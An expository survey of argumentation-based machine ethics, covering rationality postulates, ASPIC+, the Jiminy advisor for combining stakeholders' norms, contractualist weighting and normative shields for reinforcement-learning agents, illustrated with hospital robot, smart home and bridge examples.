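Even with sensible priorities, a system may accept a set of conclusions that cannot all be true. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this in several published systems. In their best-known example, John wears a wedding ring, so he is presumably married, and he often goes out late with friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Married men have wives and bachelors do not. The systems detect the conflict over whether he has a wife, but they still accept that he is both married and a bachelor because no argument attacks either conclusion.

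Caminada and Amgoud therefore propose three postulates for the conclusions a system accepts:

- *Closure*: if the strict rules lead from accepted conclusions to a further conclusion, the system accepts that one too.
- *Direct consistency*: the system never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears even after somebody applies all the strict rules to the accepted conclusions.

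The postulates apply to each extension separately and to the conclusions that all extensions share. A system that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency. If indirect consistency fails, an obvious inference that a nurse draws from the robot's conclusions may contradict another of its conclusions.

One of Caminada and Amgoud's abstract examples has the same structure as the case of the three patients and the battery that covers any two visits but not all three. Requests from R1, R2 and R3 each support a duty through a defeasible rule, "a request from this room ⇒ the robot ought to visit it". It is an axiom that the battery covers only two visits. A strict rule connects the duties to the battery:

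ought to visit R1, ought to visit R2, ought to visit R3 → the battery covers three visits

The rule rests on the assumptions that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, and that an agent with several duties ought to fulfil them all together. A philosopher who believes in true moral dilemmas would reject one of these assumptions and might let the robot accept all three duties. The assumptions seem reasonable for a robot that has to plan its route.

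With only this strict rule, no argument attacks any of the duties, so the robot accepts all three. If the definition of rebutting allows attacks on a conclusion that a strict rule draws from defeasible conclusions, the axiom about the battery defeats the conclusion that the battery covers three visits. The robot then accepts the duties but not what follows from them, which violates closure. If the definition does not allow such attacks, as in ASPIC+, the robot accepts both that the battery covers three visits and that it covers only two, which violates direct consistency.

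The remedy is to add the transpositions of each strict rule. A transposition exchanges the conclusion and one of the conditions and negates both. Here one of the three transpositions is:

ought to visit R2, ought to visit R3, the battery covers only two visits → it is not the case that the robot ought to visit R1

The duties to R2 and R3 now form an argument against the duty to R1, and every other pair forms one against the remaining duty. Under the more permissive definition of rebutting, however, the argument for visiting R1 could attack the argument against it in return, and the arguments for the other two visits could do the same. The three duties would then defend themselves and appear together in a preferred extension. Caminada and Amgoud therefore also restrict rebutting to the conclusions of defeasible rules. With both changes, every preferred extension leaves out one duty.

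Priorities reduce the choice further. The table shows the result in ASPIC+ with transposed rules and the last-link principle.

| Ranking of the duties | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | no duty | R1 and R2, R1 and R3, or R2 and R3 |
| R1 first, R2 and R3 equal | R1 | R1 and R2, or R1 and R3 |
| R1, then R2, then R3 | R1 and R2 | R1 and R2 |

ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under three conditions. The strict rules must include their transpositions (or satisfy a similar property called contraposition), the axioms must not lead to a contradiction, and the ranking of arguments must be "reasonable". A reasonable ranking has no cycles, depends only on the uncertain parts of an argument, and places arguments without uncertain parts above all others. Adding a strict step to an argument must also not raise its rank. The last-link and weakest-link principles both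 meet these requirements. Modgil and Prakken (2018) prove this result in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, along with a fourth postulate, that anyone who accepts an argument also accepts its sub-arguments.

If there are no strict rules or axioms, the postulates hold for every ranking. This guarantee is of little use, because the robot would then have no rule connecting its duties to its battery, so it would accept all three duties and its conclusions would count as consistent.

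Satisfying the postulates does not prevent bad reasoning either. If designers made the rescue norm strict, "in danger → ought to enter", so that nothing could override it, the transposed rule would be "not the case that the robot ought to enter → the patient is not in danger". The robot outside R2 could then argue from the request for privacy to a duty to stay outside, from there to the absence of a duty to enter, and from that to the patient not being in danger. If d3 ranks above d1, this argument defeats the evidence of the alarm. The robot's conclusions would be consistent, but it would have inferred a fact about the patient's condition from a norm about privacy. Important norms should therefore be defeasible rules with a high priority.

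Adding too many strict rules causes a different problem. Caminada and Amgoud considered including everything that follows from the strict rules in classical logic, where a contradiction implies any statement. Suppose the robot has equally strong arguments for and against opening a window. It could combine them into an argument against rescuing a patient. Under the grounded rule, this argument would block the rescue unless the rescue norm ranked higher. Adding only transpositions avoids this problem and requires few extra rules, since a strict rule with three conditions has only three transpositions.

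### Acting on what the robot accepts

With three equal duties, a robot that acted only on the grounded extension would visit no patients, although each preferred extension would send it to two. A design that uses the grounded rule therefore needs a fallback to ensure that the robot eventually acts.

The robot could instead act on conclusions that all the preferred extensions share. Every extension supports going to at least two rooms, and therefore leaving the charging station. The conclusion "the robot ought to leave the station" is justified under Caminada and Amgoud's definition, because each extension contains some argument for it. Modgil and Prakken's stricter definition requires the same argument to appear in every extension. No argument does, because the three arguments for leaving start from separate duties to R1, R2 and R3, so a robot using this definition would stay at the station.

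Once the robot has left, it still has to choose two rooms, and to do that it must commit to one preferred extension. It should keep to its choice until something relevant changes. If it chose again at every corridor, it might turn back from R1 to go to R3 and then turn back again.

It is reasonable for a robot to commit to one preferred extension when choosing between duties, but dangerous when settling questions of fact. If one sensor indicates that the patient in R2 is breathing and another that she is not, there are two preferred extensions, and a robot that picked one would be choosing what to believe about her. It is safer to use the grounded rule for facts and the preferred rule for actions. But the robot would then accept neither claim about her breathing, so a duty that applies only when a patient has stopped breathing would not arise. The designers would need a norm for such doubt,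 such as "if the sensors disagree about a patient's breathing, the robot ought to check".

The two rules also differ in how much computation they require. With n arguments, the robot finds the grounded extension after at most n rounds of adding the arguments it can defend, and each round only requires going through the list of defeats. Preferred extensions can be far more numerous. Twenty independent ties between two arguments produce 2²⁰, or more than a million. Deciding whether an argument belongs to all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder than the NP-complete problem of deciding whether it belongs to at least one. To show that an argument is not in all of them, a program has to find a preferred extension without it, and to confirm that a set is preferred, it has to check that no larger admissible set contains it. A robot that only has to act needs just one preferred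 extension, but finding a non-empty one can also be hard in the worst case.

The robot has to construct the arguments before it can settle conflicts between them. If a norm has ten conditions and the robot can establish each in two ways, there are 1,024 arguments for the same conclusion. Caminada and Amgoud point out that a program can often answer a question about one conclusion by constructing only the arguments relevant to it. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, who acknowledge that reasoning in ASPIC+ is hard in general, suggest that a language model could select the arguments. This would save time but could make the result wrong, because an argument that is never constructed cannot defeat any other. If the model overlooked the argument for protecting the smoker's privacy, the assistant would disclose the secret, and the record of its reasoning would contain no visible error.

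### After a norm has been broken

Some norms apply only once another has been broken. Philosophers call the duties they create contrary-to-duty obligations. The hospital might have three norms for its robot:

- n1: a patient sends a request ⇒ the robot ought to answer within five minutes
- n2: the robot did not answer within five minutes ⇒ it ought to call staff
- n3: the robot ought to answer within five minutes ⇒ it ought not to call staff (who would come for nothing)

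The word "ought" is essential in these rules. If the designers wrote n1 as "a patient sends a request ⇒ the robot answers within five minutes", the fact that the robot did not answer would defeat the conclusion. The robot would treat its failure as an exception to the rule, like a bird that does not fly, and would not recognize a breach. With "ought" in the rule, the robot accepts both "the robot ought to have answered" and "the robot did not answer", because both can be true.

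Suppose the five minutes have passed. Under n1, the request supports a duty to answer, which under n3 supports a duty not to call staff. Under n2, the missed deadline supports a duty to call staff. If n2 and n3 have equal priority, the arguments for and against calling staff defeat each other and the grounded extension contains neither, so a robot that has already missed the deadline would also fail to call staff.

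It seems better to add the undercutting rule "the robot did not answer within five minutes ⇒ n3 does not apply" than to rank n2 above n3. The reason for not calling staff was that the robot would be there itself, and that reason no longer holds once the robot has failed to come. An undercutting attack also succeeds regardless of priorities, so a later change in the ranking could not bring the problem back.

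The robot must not be able to use n2 to avoid a request while it still has time to answer. If it could treat its own intention to ignore the request as a fact, it could infer in the first minute that it ought to call staff, and then leave for the charging station instead of answering. The robot should therefore add the missed deadline to its facts only when it can no longer answer in time.

Justified breaches need separate treatment. When the robot told the nurse about the tablet because health ranked above autonomy, the argument for keeping the confidence was defeated. The duty to keep quiet was therefore no longer among the robot's accepted conclusions, so a norm such as "if the robot breaks a duty, it ought to apologise" would not apply. The patient might still deserve to hear what happened. Designers can provide for this with a norm that depends on the act itself, and so applies even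 when the disclosure was right, such as "the robot has passed on a confidence ⇒ it ought to tell the patient".

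## Combining the norms of several parties

Ranking norms is harder when they come from different parties, since each party has a reason to put its own first. A smart home, for example, is subject to the law, its manufacturer's policies and the rules of the family who live there. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposed a program, named after Pinocchio's conscience, that would bring such parties to an agreement by argument and advise the machine. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) worked the proposal out in detail and changed much of it. Representatives of the government and the manufacturer cannot be available whenever the home needs moral advice, so each party supplies its norms in advance.

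In the 2019 example, a home that monitors its own air detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, tell only the parents, or tell the parents and call the police.

The result of a vote among the parties would depend on who counts as a party. With one vote each, the family and the manufacturer would outvote the law two to one, and the police would not be told, but the result could change if the parents and the child voted separately. A vote also gives an opinion full weight even if it rests on a factual mistake.

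A fixed order of authority has different problems. If the law always came first, the home would report every offence it noticed, and Liao and colleagues doubt that anybody would buy such a device. If the family always came first, they could override any law by writing a rule against it. Individual people also have conflicting preferences. As pedestrians, they want cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several people in the road, but they would rather not buy one.

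### The smart home

In 2019, Liao and colleagues constructed five arguments:

- A, from the parents: do not call the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, the home should tell the parents about bad behaviour, and once they know, it should leave the police out.
- B, from the law: call the police. A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and the police should hear about illegal behaviour.
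- C, from the manufacturer: do not call the police. The company should do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the child: if the smoking has a medical purpose, one cannot infer that it is illegal.
- E, from the home's own observations: the smoking is recreational.

A and B attack each other, as do B and C. D undercuts B, but E attacks D, and nothing attacks E. The preferred extensions are therefore {B, E} and {A, C, E}, and the grounded extension contains only E. Without the observation, D would defeat B, and the home would accept A, C and D and not involve the police. A vote would have counted the child's opinion with or without the observation.

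A also contains the step "tell the parents", which no argument attacks. If we treat this step as a separate argument, it belongs to both preferred extensions. The home should then tell the parents under either extension, and the parties disagree only about the police.

### Comparing sets of values

The 2019 version chooses between the two extensions by comparing the values they promote. It ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. B promotes legality and health, while A and C together promote all of these values except legality.

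The home needs a rule that extends this ranking from single values to sets of values. Liao and colleagues consider two:

- Under the democratic rule, a set V is at least as good as a set W if, for every value in W, some value in V ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist rule, V is at least as good as W if W contains some value that every value in V equals or outranks.

When all the values form a single ranking, the democratic rule compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares the lowest. The highest value behind {B, E} is legality and the highest behind {A, C, E} is responsibility, so under the democratic rule the home calls the police. The elitist rule produces a tie because health is the lowest value in both sets.

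The first row of the table gives this result. The other rows show the results of changing the ranking or the values attached to a norm.

| Case | Democratic rule | Elitist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking and values | police | tie |
| Responsibility moves above legality | no police | tie |
| Health moves from last to first | tie | police |
| The parents no longer cite health | police | no police |
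| The manufacturer also cites legality | tie | tie |

Neither rule seems a good guide to what the home should do. Under the democratic rule, one top-ranked value decides the outcome, and the four other values on the family's side have no effect. The elitist rule penalises the parents for citing their child's health, since they would win if they asked for the same thing without mentioning it. Similarly, the manufacturer could turn a defeat into a tie under the democratic rule by attaching "legality" to its argument, and it could cite its norm about obeying the law in support. Both rules also ignore how far an action promotes a value, and it is far from obvious that a police visit would improve the teenager's health.

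### From values to three steps

The final version drops the values, along with both rules for comparing sets. It also replaces the smart home with a smart speaker and distinguishes three kinds of norm. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what, such as "a minor smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour". A regulative norm creates a duty, and a permissive norm makes an exception to one. In a conflict, definitions and permissions override duties, and observed facts override definitions and duties.

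A duty can no longer serve as a premise for a further norm. This rules out A in its original form, where a duty not to call the police follows from a duty to tell the parents. The change seems right because, without it, if the parents were abroad and nobody could reach them, the home could have justified not calling the police by its duty to tell the parents, even though it had not told them.

The advisor begins by working out which duties each party would accept on its own. If none of them conflict, it passes them all to the agent. When a smart hospital detects ordinary smoke, for example, every party may recommend sounding the fire alarm. If there is a conflict, the advisor takes up to three steps:

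1. It puts all the parties' arguments into one graph. This adds attacks between the arguments of different parties.
2. It pools the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several parties. This adds arguments, along with the attacks they bring.
3. It applies rules about whose norms prevail in the situation at hand. This revises the attacks, removing some and reversing others.

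(The paper's abstract lists the first two changes in the opposite order, but its definitions match the order given here.)

The speaker's manufacturer is registered in Norway. The speaker collects its users' data and has picked up signs of a serious danger to the public. The law requires the speaker to act lawfully and businesses in Norway to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The user wants the speaker to protect privacy and to report serious dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when there is such a danger, and also defines a company registered in Norway as doing business there.

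| Stage | Change to the graph | Duties the speaker could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | none | act lawfully (law); protect privacy (user); collect data (manufacturer) |
| Step 1 | adds attacks | collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy |
| Step 2 | adds arguments | act lawfully, report and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
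| Step 3 | revises attacks | act lawfully, report and follow the GDPR |

At first, the user's duty to protect privacy defeats their duty to report. The duty to report returns in step 1 because the manufacturer's argument defeats the privacy argument. The duty to act lawfully no longer holds in that step because the other two parties each have an argument that defeats it. Step 2 combines the manufacturer's definition with the law's norm about businesses, which produces a duty to follow the GDPR. This raises the number of conflicting pairs of duties from two to five. In step 3, one rule places the law above the manufacturer because the device collects data, and another places the law above the user because there is a danger, which leaves only one set of duties.

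The verdict is odd because the speaker follows the GDPR, a privacy law, but rejects the duty to protect its users' privacy. This happens because all the parties share a list of conflicts in which protecting privacy is incompatible with acting lawfully. Whoever writes the list can therefore shape the outcome before any party puts forward an argument.

### The smart home in three steps

One can apply the final version's method to the smart home, although that version does not return to the example. Suppose the parents replace their old norm with a simpler one, that the home should not involve the police if a child behaves badly. The manufacturer has a norm against reporting customers, and the law requires a call to the police. Step 1 adds attacks in both directions, but all the duties have equal priority, so the dilemma remains.

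Step 2 could resolve it. Suppose the law waives the duty to call the police while a guardian is dealing with the child, and the family adds a definition that a parent who is at home counts as such a guardian. Neither party can derive a permission from its own norms alone, but the two norms together produce an argument that the home need not call the police when a parent is there. This permission defeats the duty to call, so the home tells only the parents. The parties agree without anybody deciding which of them is more important, which is probably the most attractive feature of the design.

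If both parents are out, the exception does not apply and the advisor goes on to step 3. A rule might place the family above the law when nobody is in danger. The law's attack on the parents' argument would then fail, and the home would not call the police. Another rule might place the law above the family when a life is in danger, but this rule alone would not make the home call the police. The manufacturer's argument has the same priority as the law's, so it can defeat the law's argument and thereby defend the parents' argument, which leaves two preferred extensions. For the home to call the police, the designers would also have to place the law above the manufacturer.

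Sometimes a dilemma remains after all three steps. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor could then either leave the agent's options unrestricted or pass on the duties from a largest possible group of extensions that do not conflict, but they do not choose between the two. With the first option, the home's ordinary program would decide whether to call the police, although the parties set up the advisor for this kind of question.

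*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents the separation of the parties as a practical advantage because it makes the agent's norms more flexible and modular. If the country legalised marijuana, somebody could update the law's norms without changing the other parties' norms. But step 2 combines norms from different parties, so even a small change to one party's norms could create or remove arguments that involve the others, and a reviewer would still have to retest the whole system.

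### What the proofs guarantee

Liao and colleagues prove that no extension contains contradictory facts or duties, or a duty that conflicts with an accepted permission. The advisor therefore satisfies the postulates of Caminada and Amgoud, though partly because it has no strict rules. It could still miss a conflict among three duties, as in the example of the three patients, where the battery covers only two visits.

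Step 1 keeps every attack within a party, step 2 keeps every argument and attack from step 1, and only step 3 can remove an attack. The advisor can also rank the parties before it works out their duties, which should save some computation. Stable extensions are conflict-free sets of arguments that defeat every argument outside them. Their conclusions match those of a largest possible consistent selection of norms, so the advisor does not drop a norm needlessly. But a stable extension may not exist, and the worked example uses preferred extensions instead.

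None of these results shows that the three steps will resolve a dilemma. The proposition about the advisor's possible answers establishes only that, at each stage, a dilemma either exists or does not. The paper leaves the conditions under which each step succeeds to future work.

For a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor should go through as many steps as it can before a deadline, since they expect later steps to give better recommendations. For sensitive uses, they suggest that it could stop at the first step without a dilemma, to avoid ranking the parties unnecessarily. But the speaker example shows that a later step can also increase the number of conflicts, so a car that reached its deadline just after step 2 might be worse off than if it had stopped after step 1.

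### Gaining by adding norms

The 2019 version warns that the user may gain an unfair advantage if the manufacturer and the lawmakers have to submit their norms first, because the user can read those norms before writing any. The 2023 version offers two safeguards. The norms are public, so other parties can criticise them, and the rules in step 3 can correct for a party's bias.

These safeguards are weaker than they look because, under the printed definitions, permissions prevail over duties regardless of who issues them. Suppose the family adds the norm "if the child is in the house, the home need not call the police". In step 1, this permission defeats the law's duty to call them. Even a rule in step 3 that placed the law above the family could not reverse the result, because those rules only change priorities between arguments of the same kind, such as two duties.

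A legal permission to call the police would defeat the parents' and the manufacturer's duties not to call them, leaving no duty concerning the police on either side. Liao and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's point that a lower authority cannot forbid what a higher one permits. A natural addition would be that a lower authority's permission cannot cancel a higher one's duty. Letting the rules in step 3 rank permissions against duties would prevent such cancellations.

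A party could also exploit arguments that combine several parties' norms. When step 3 compares two arguments, it ignores any party that contributed to both. Suppose one duty rests on the law alone, and a conflicting duty rests on a legal norm and a definition from the family. Step 3 ignores the law, which leaves only the family to compare. Read literally, the formal definition of this comparison then gives priority to the mixed argument, even if the rules rank the law above the family. If the law had a norm against reporting private matters, a family could exploit this by defining whatever happens at home as a "private matter".

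The final version does block one circular argument. Suppose the law prevails over the family whenever a life is in danger, and the law's norms define marijuana smoke as such a danger. If the family has an argument that defeats this definition outright, the advisor cannot use the ranking to save the definition, because it must be able to accept that a life is in danger before it uses the ranking. But if the definition and the family's argument defeat each other, both can survive in separate extensions, and the dilemma remains.

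### Reasons that belong to individuals

In the contractualist framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, the parties are individual people. Following Scanlon, the framework requires their objections to be both personal and generic, meaning that anyone in the same position could raise them.

Neither the law nor a manufacturer can take part in its own right. In the smart home, the teenager could object to a criminal record, and the parents to losing their say in how they raise their child. Only somebody with a stake in the matter, such as a neighbour whose younger son buys marijuana from the teenager, could argue for calling the police. This prevents a company's concern for its reputation from counting against a child's interests. However, a home that used only this framework could break a law on reporting crimes, and that law would not appear in its record of arguments. The designers would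 have to add legal duties separately.

The filter that keeps minor concerns out of the debate tests each of a person's concerns separately. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues take the weights and thresholds from an earlier framework by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, which is stricter because it discards a fact for a person if the fact falls short on even one value. In the case of the secret cigarette, the stricter filter would remove the partner's concern about autonomy along with the weak concern about privacy, leaving nobody to argue for disclosure.

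A concern that passes the filter supports an argument only if further conditions hold. The smoker's concern about autonomy also reaches the threshold, but only the recipient of information can argue that the information would help them make better choices. A person also cannot object to an action merely because it would injure someone else. The designers express these conditions as facts that nobody can dispute, such as who owns the information and who would receive it.

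Each argument normally contains one concern and ends with a verdict for or against the action. The action may never be a premise, because the assistant could then reason from "I will disclose the secret" to further reasons for or against disclosing it.

In the earlier framework, each person has a separate set of arguments, and the group accepts only what everyone accepts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues object that this is often too cautious. Suppose a car can either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for the car to swerve, and its owner has a weak reason against it. If they accept different arguments, the group might accept neither option. If the reasons compete directly instead, the pedestrian's stronger reason wins and the car swerves.

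### One sleeper and forty cold neighbours

The framework does not add up different people's concerns, which can protect people from a majority. If forty neighbours each had a moderate interest in hearing about the cigarette, their number would not entitle them to learn the smoker's secret.

The same rule is harder to accept when the forty neighbours are cold. Suppose a building's control system can run a noisy boiler overnight. One resident gives undisturbed sleep a weight of 3, and the forty others each give warmth a weight of 2. The system leaves the boiler off. A contractualist can reply that no single neighbour has a complaint as serious as the sleeper's, and that nobody experiences the sum of forty people's discomfort. But a critic can accept both points and still think that forty cold people matter more than one cold person, so the reply seems circular.

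Ties are a further problem. Suppose a robot can save one person from the east wing of a burning house or five from the west wing, and every life has the same weight. The arguments for the two options tie, so the robot reaches no verdict. Even someone who doesn't accept that many small harms outweigh a large one could accept that the number of people harmed should break a tie between equal harms. The designers could add this rule as a fallback without changing any other result.

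Another option is to add up only the concerns that are close in weight to the strongest one. The forty cold neighbours would then outweigh the sleeper, but forty people with a passing curiosity would still not outweigh the smoker. This would take more work, because the system would have to compare groups of arguments instead of pairs, and someone would have to decide what counts as close.

The framework does not add up the concerns of a single person. If an action deprives one resident of privacy, sleep and health, each with a weight of 3, her case is no stronger than that of someone who loses only privacy. Scanlon's ban on combining different people's objections does not obviously require this. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave arguments with several moral reasons to future work. They also acknowledge that the framework judges one action at a time and ignores cumulative effects. The cold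 neighbours could lose by the same narrow margin every night of the winter, and no decision would take the earlier ones into account.

The Jiminy advisor doesn't settle conflicts by majority either. Ten more parties with norms against calling the police would not by themselves break the tie in step 1.

### Who has the last word

Both designs depend on an order that somebody has to supply. In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to rank the values when approving a system, but thought that users could set the ranking for non-critical systems. They added that the parties might need another layer of argument to agree on the ranking. The final version replaces it with rules about whose norms prevail in which circumstances. This is an improvement because a party can accept that the law comes first in an emergency without accepting that it always does. But the paper takes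 these rules as given, and whoever writes them decides every case that reaches step 3. The paper also mentions a possible off switch that would let users disengage the advisor. A family could then use it just before the home called the police, which would make the users the highest authority.

In the contractualist framework, whoever sets the weights has this power. A person gains nothing by adding arguments, but could still exaggerate a weight. If, as Scanlon's theory holds, a valid objection is one that anybody in the same position could raise, a remedy could be to assign weights to positions instead of individuals. Everyone whose secret is at stake would then have the same claim to privacy, however strongly they insisted on it. But unless people who do not mind disclosure gave their consent, the assistant would protect them as strongly as those who do mind.

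Neither Liao and colleagues nor Marcos-Vidal and colleagues report a trial with real stakeholders. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people trust contractualist reasoning more than utilitarian or deontological reasoning, in social robots as well as in other people, but that research does not test the framework's verdicts. A trial of the Jiminy advisor could be fairly simple. Liao and colleagues suggest that an engineer could give each party a table of situations and ask which action the party recommends in each. Parents, teenagers, a manufacturer and a lawyer could fill in such tables for the smart home, then say whether they accept the advisor's decisions in situations that none of them had foreseen.

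## Binding a learning agent to the verdict

The Jiminy advisor can identify an agent's duties, but this has no effect unless the agent acts on them. Many autonomous systems learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, which produces a table or neural network of numbers in which nobody can look up a duty. Designers therefore need a way to make the learned behaviour comply with the outcome of the arguments.

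A learning agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Designers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. The agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. One common method estimates, for every state s and action a, the value

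Q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards the agent will receive if it takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The designers also attach labels to the states, such as "somebody is in the water", so that moral rules can apply.

### Blocking actions or changing the reward

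A shield sits between the policy and the world. At each step it computes which actions the agent may take, and the policy chooses only among those. This works with any policy, even one that has barely begun to learn. If the set of permitted actions is correct and never empty, the agent will never take a forbidden action. But someone has to define which actions comply with which duty in every state, and the moral reasoning has to run at every step.

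A shield that judges each step separately can also let the agent enter a state where every action is forbidden. Suppose the delivery cart may not stop or reverse in a narrow corridor, and may not pass the ward at the far end at night. Entering the corridor at night breaks none of these norms, so the shield permits it, even though the cart will then have no permitted action.

Neufeld and colleagues' 2021 normative supervisor, an early shield of this kind, had the same weakness. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* points out that the supervised agent could take a legal action that later made a violation unavoidable. The agent also had not learned which violation would do the least damage when no legal action was left. Neufeld later used a version of the other approach, changing the reward, by training an agent to predict its own violations.

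In this approach, designers turn the moral verdict into a training signal. The agent can learn to foresee violations several steps ahead, even when outcomes are partly random, and it needs no moral reasoning after training. But it learns by committing violations, so at least the early training should take place in a simulator. Its learned estimates may also be wrong for states it rarely visited. *Acting for the Right Reasons* also objects that rewards require designers to put a number on an action's moral quality, and that such a number provides no justification.

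### Horty's default logic

*Acting for the Right Reasons* therefore proposes a shield. It takes its logic from John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), which represents a normative reason as a default rule X → Y, meaning that the fact X counts in favour of doing Y. A default theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of default rules, and a priority order on the rules, which need not rank every pair.

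A scenario S is any set of default rules that the agent might act on. Horty then sorts the rules as follows:

- A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- A rule is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S imply that its own conclusion is false.
- A rule is *defeated* if some triggered rule has higher priority and, given the facts, a conclusion that excludes its own.

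S is a *proper scenario* if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty regards a proper scenario as a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could choose.

The shield uses a simple version of this logic, in which premises are observed facts and conclusions are types of action, so no rule can trigger another. This makes the proper scenarios easy to find. Once every rule that is defeated or has a false premise is removed, each largest possible group of remaining rules that the agent can follow together is a proper scenario. At least one always exists if the facts are consistent. The published algorithm instead tests every set of rules at every step, so twenty rules would require more than a million tests per step.

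### The bridge

The worked example is a small grid with a narrow bridge between a northern and a southern shore. An agent has to carry a package from north to south as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall off the bridge. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes them into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can move in four directions, stand idle, or pull a person out of a neighbouring square.

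Its rules are:

- δ₁: somebody is on the bridge → wait in front of it
- δ₂: somebody is drowning → rescue them

To check whether two duties conflict, the program uses a list, for each type of action, of every first step that could lead to it. Suppose the agent is at the northern end of the bridge and the drowning person is beyond it. The only first step towards a rescue is south, and waiting allows every action except south. The two lists have nothing in common, so the program adds the fact that the agent cannot both wait and rescue the person.

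| Situation | Proper scenarios | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person on the bridge | {δ₁} | wait |
| Only a person in the water | {δ₂} | rescue |
| Both, and the agent can do both | {δ₁, δ₂} | wait and rescue |
| Both, but the duties conflict and δ₂ has priority | {δ₂} | rescue |
| Both, but the duties conflict and neither has priority | {δ₁} and {δ₂} | one or the other |

The shield permits only the actions that appear on the list of every duty in the chosen scenario. If the agent has to wait, for example, it may do anything except go south, and its policy picks the permitted action with the highest expected reward.

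*Acting for the Right Reasons* gives the duty to rescue priority and describes this as intuitively convincing. The priority is convincing if the agent has time to pull both people out of the water. If the agent has time for only one, it pushes a bystander to their death to save somebody else, which is hard to defend. Neither rule mentions time, so the rules cannot distinguish these cases. The designers could add the rule "there is no time to save both → wait" and rank it first.

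Under Horty's definition of defeat, however, adding a rule can have surprising effects. Suppose a lifeguard is already swimming towards the drowning person, and a third rule, ranked above δ₂, requires the agent to leave the rescue to the lifeguard. This rule defeats δ₂, but δ₂ is still triggered and ranks above δ₁, so it still defeats δ₁. The only remaining duty is to leave the rescue to the lifeguard, and the shield would let the agent walk onto the bridge and push the other person off. In one of Dung's frameworks, the lifeguard rule would defend δ₁ by attacking δ₂, and the agent would wait. A simple remedy would be to let only undefeated rules defeat others.

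### When two scenarios tie

If neither δ₁ nor δ₂ has priority over the other, then on what Horty calls the conflict account, the agent ought to wait and also ought to rescue, although it cannot do both. On the disjunctive account, it ought to do one or the other. The shield follows the disjunctive account, so it selects one proper scenario at random and enforces all the duties in it.

Random choice is defensible when the reasons really are balanced, but the published algorithm draws again at every step. Suppose the agent is six steps away from a person who will drown in ten steps, the conflict persists throughout, and the agent stands still whenever it draws "wait". It reaches the person in time only if it draws "rescue" at least six times out of ten, and the probability of that is about 38 per cent. An agent that drew once and kept to the result would succeed half the time. It would also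 avoid pushing somebody off the bridge for a rescue that it then failed to complete.

### Learning from an objection

The designers do not have to write all the rules in advance. A *moral judge*, which can be a person or a program, watches the agent and objects when it does something impermissible. The objection has a fixed form: the agent should have performed an action of type φ, for reason X. The agent then does two things:

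1. It adds the rule X → φ, unless it already has it.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it had acted on.

Suppose the agent has both rules but no priority between them, and its random draw makes it wait while somebody drowns. The judge objects that the agent should have attempted a rescue because the person was drowning. The agent already has δ₂, so it only adds that δ₂ ranks above δ₁. The next time it faces the same conflict, there is only one proper scenario, and the agent goes to the rescue.

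This is an attractive way to correct a machine because people naturally criticise one another like this, and they don't need to understand the policy's numbers to do it. It also generalises very quickly, since a single objection creates a strict priority that holds wherever the two rules conflict, even if the judge objected because of something specific to that case. The agent never deletes a rule or a priority, so a judge can correct a mistake only by adding something that overrides it.

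The worst case arises when judges disagree. Suppose the agent has learned to put the rescue first, and another judge objects that it should have waited because somebody was on the bridge. The agent adds the priority of δ₁ over δ₂ but keeps the opposite priority too. Each rule now defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one, which contains no duties, so the shield permits everything. Even if both judges were conscientious, the agent may now push one person into the water and ignore another who is drowning. *Acting for the Right Reasons* leaves inconsistent feedback to future work and proposes starting with an automated judge whose objections are always consistent. Until somebody solves the problem, the program should at least reject any priority that would create a cycle and report the disagreement.

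### From the bridge to a working agent

*Acting for the Right Reasons* contains no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) develops the design further and presents the first implementation, along with software that generates different versions of the bridge world and a rule-based program that acts as the judge.

Dargasz treats the duty not to push people off the bridge as a constraint, which a shield can enforce by blocking certain steps, and the duty to rescue somebody as a task, which the agent has to know how to do. A shield can block every action except those that lead to the drowning person, but only if somebody has already worked out which ones do. In a large world, training a separate neural network to carry out rescues is more practical. The agent's reasoning unit then infers which duties apply and uses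 the component responsible for each.

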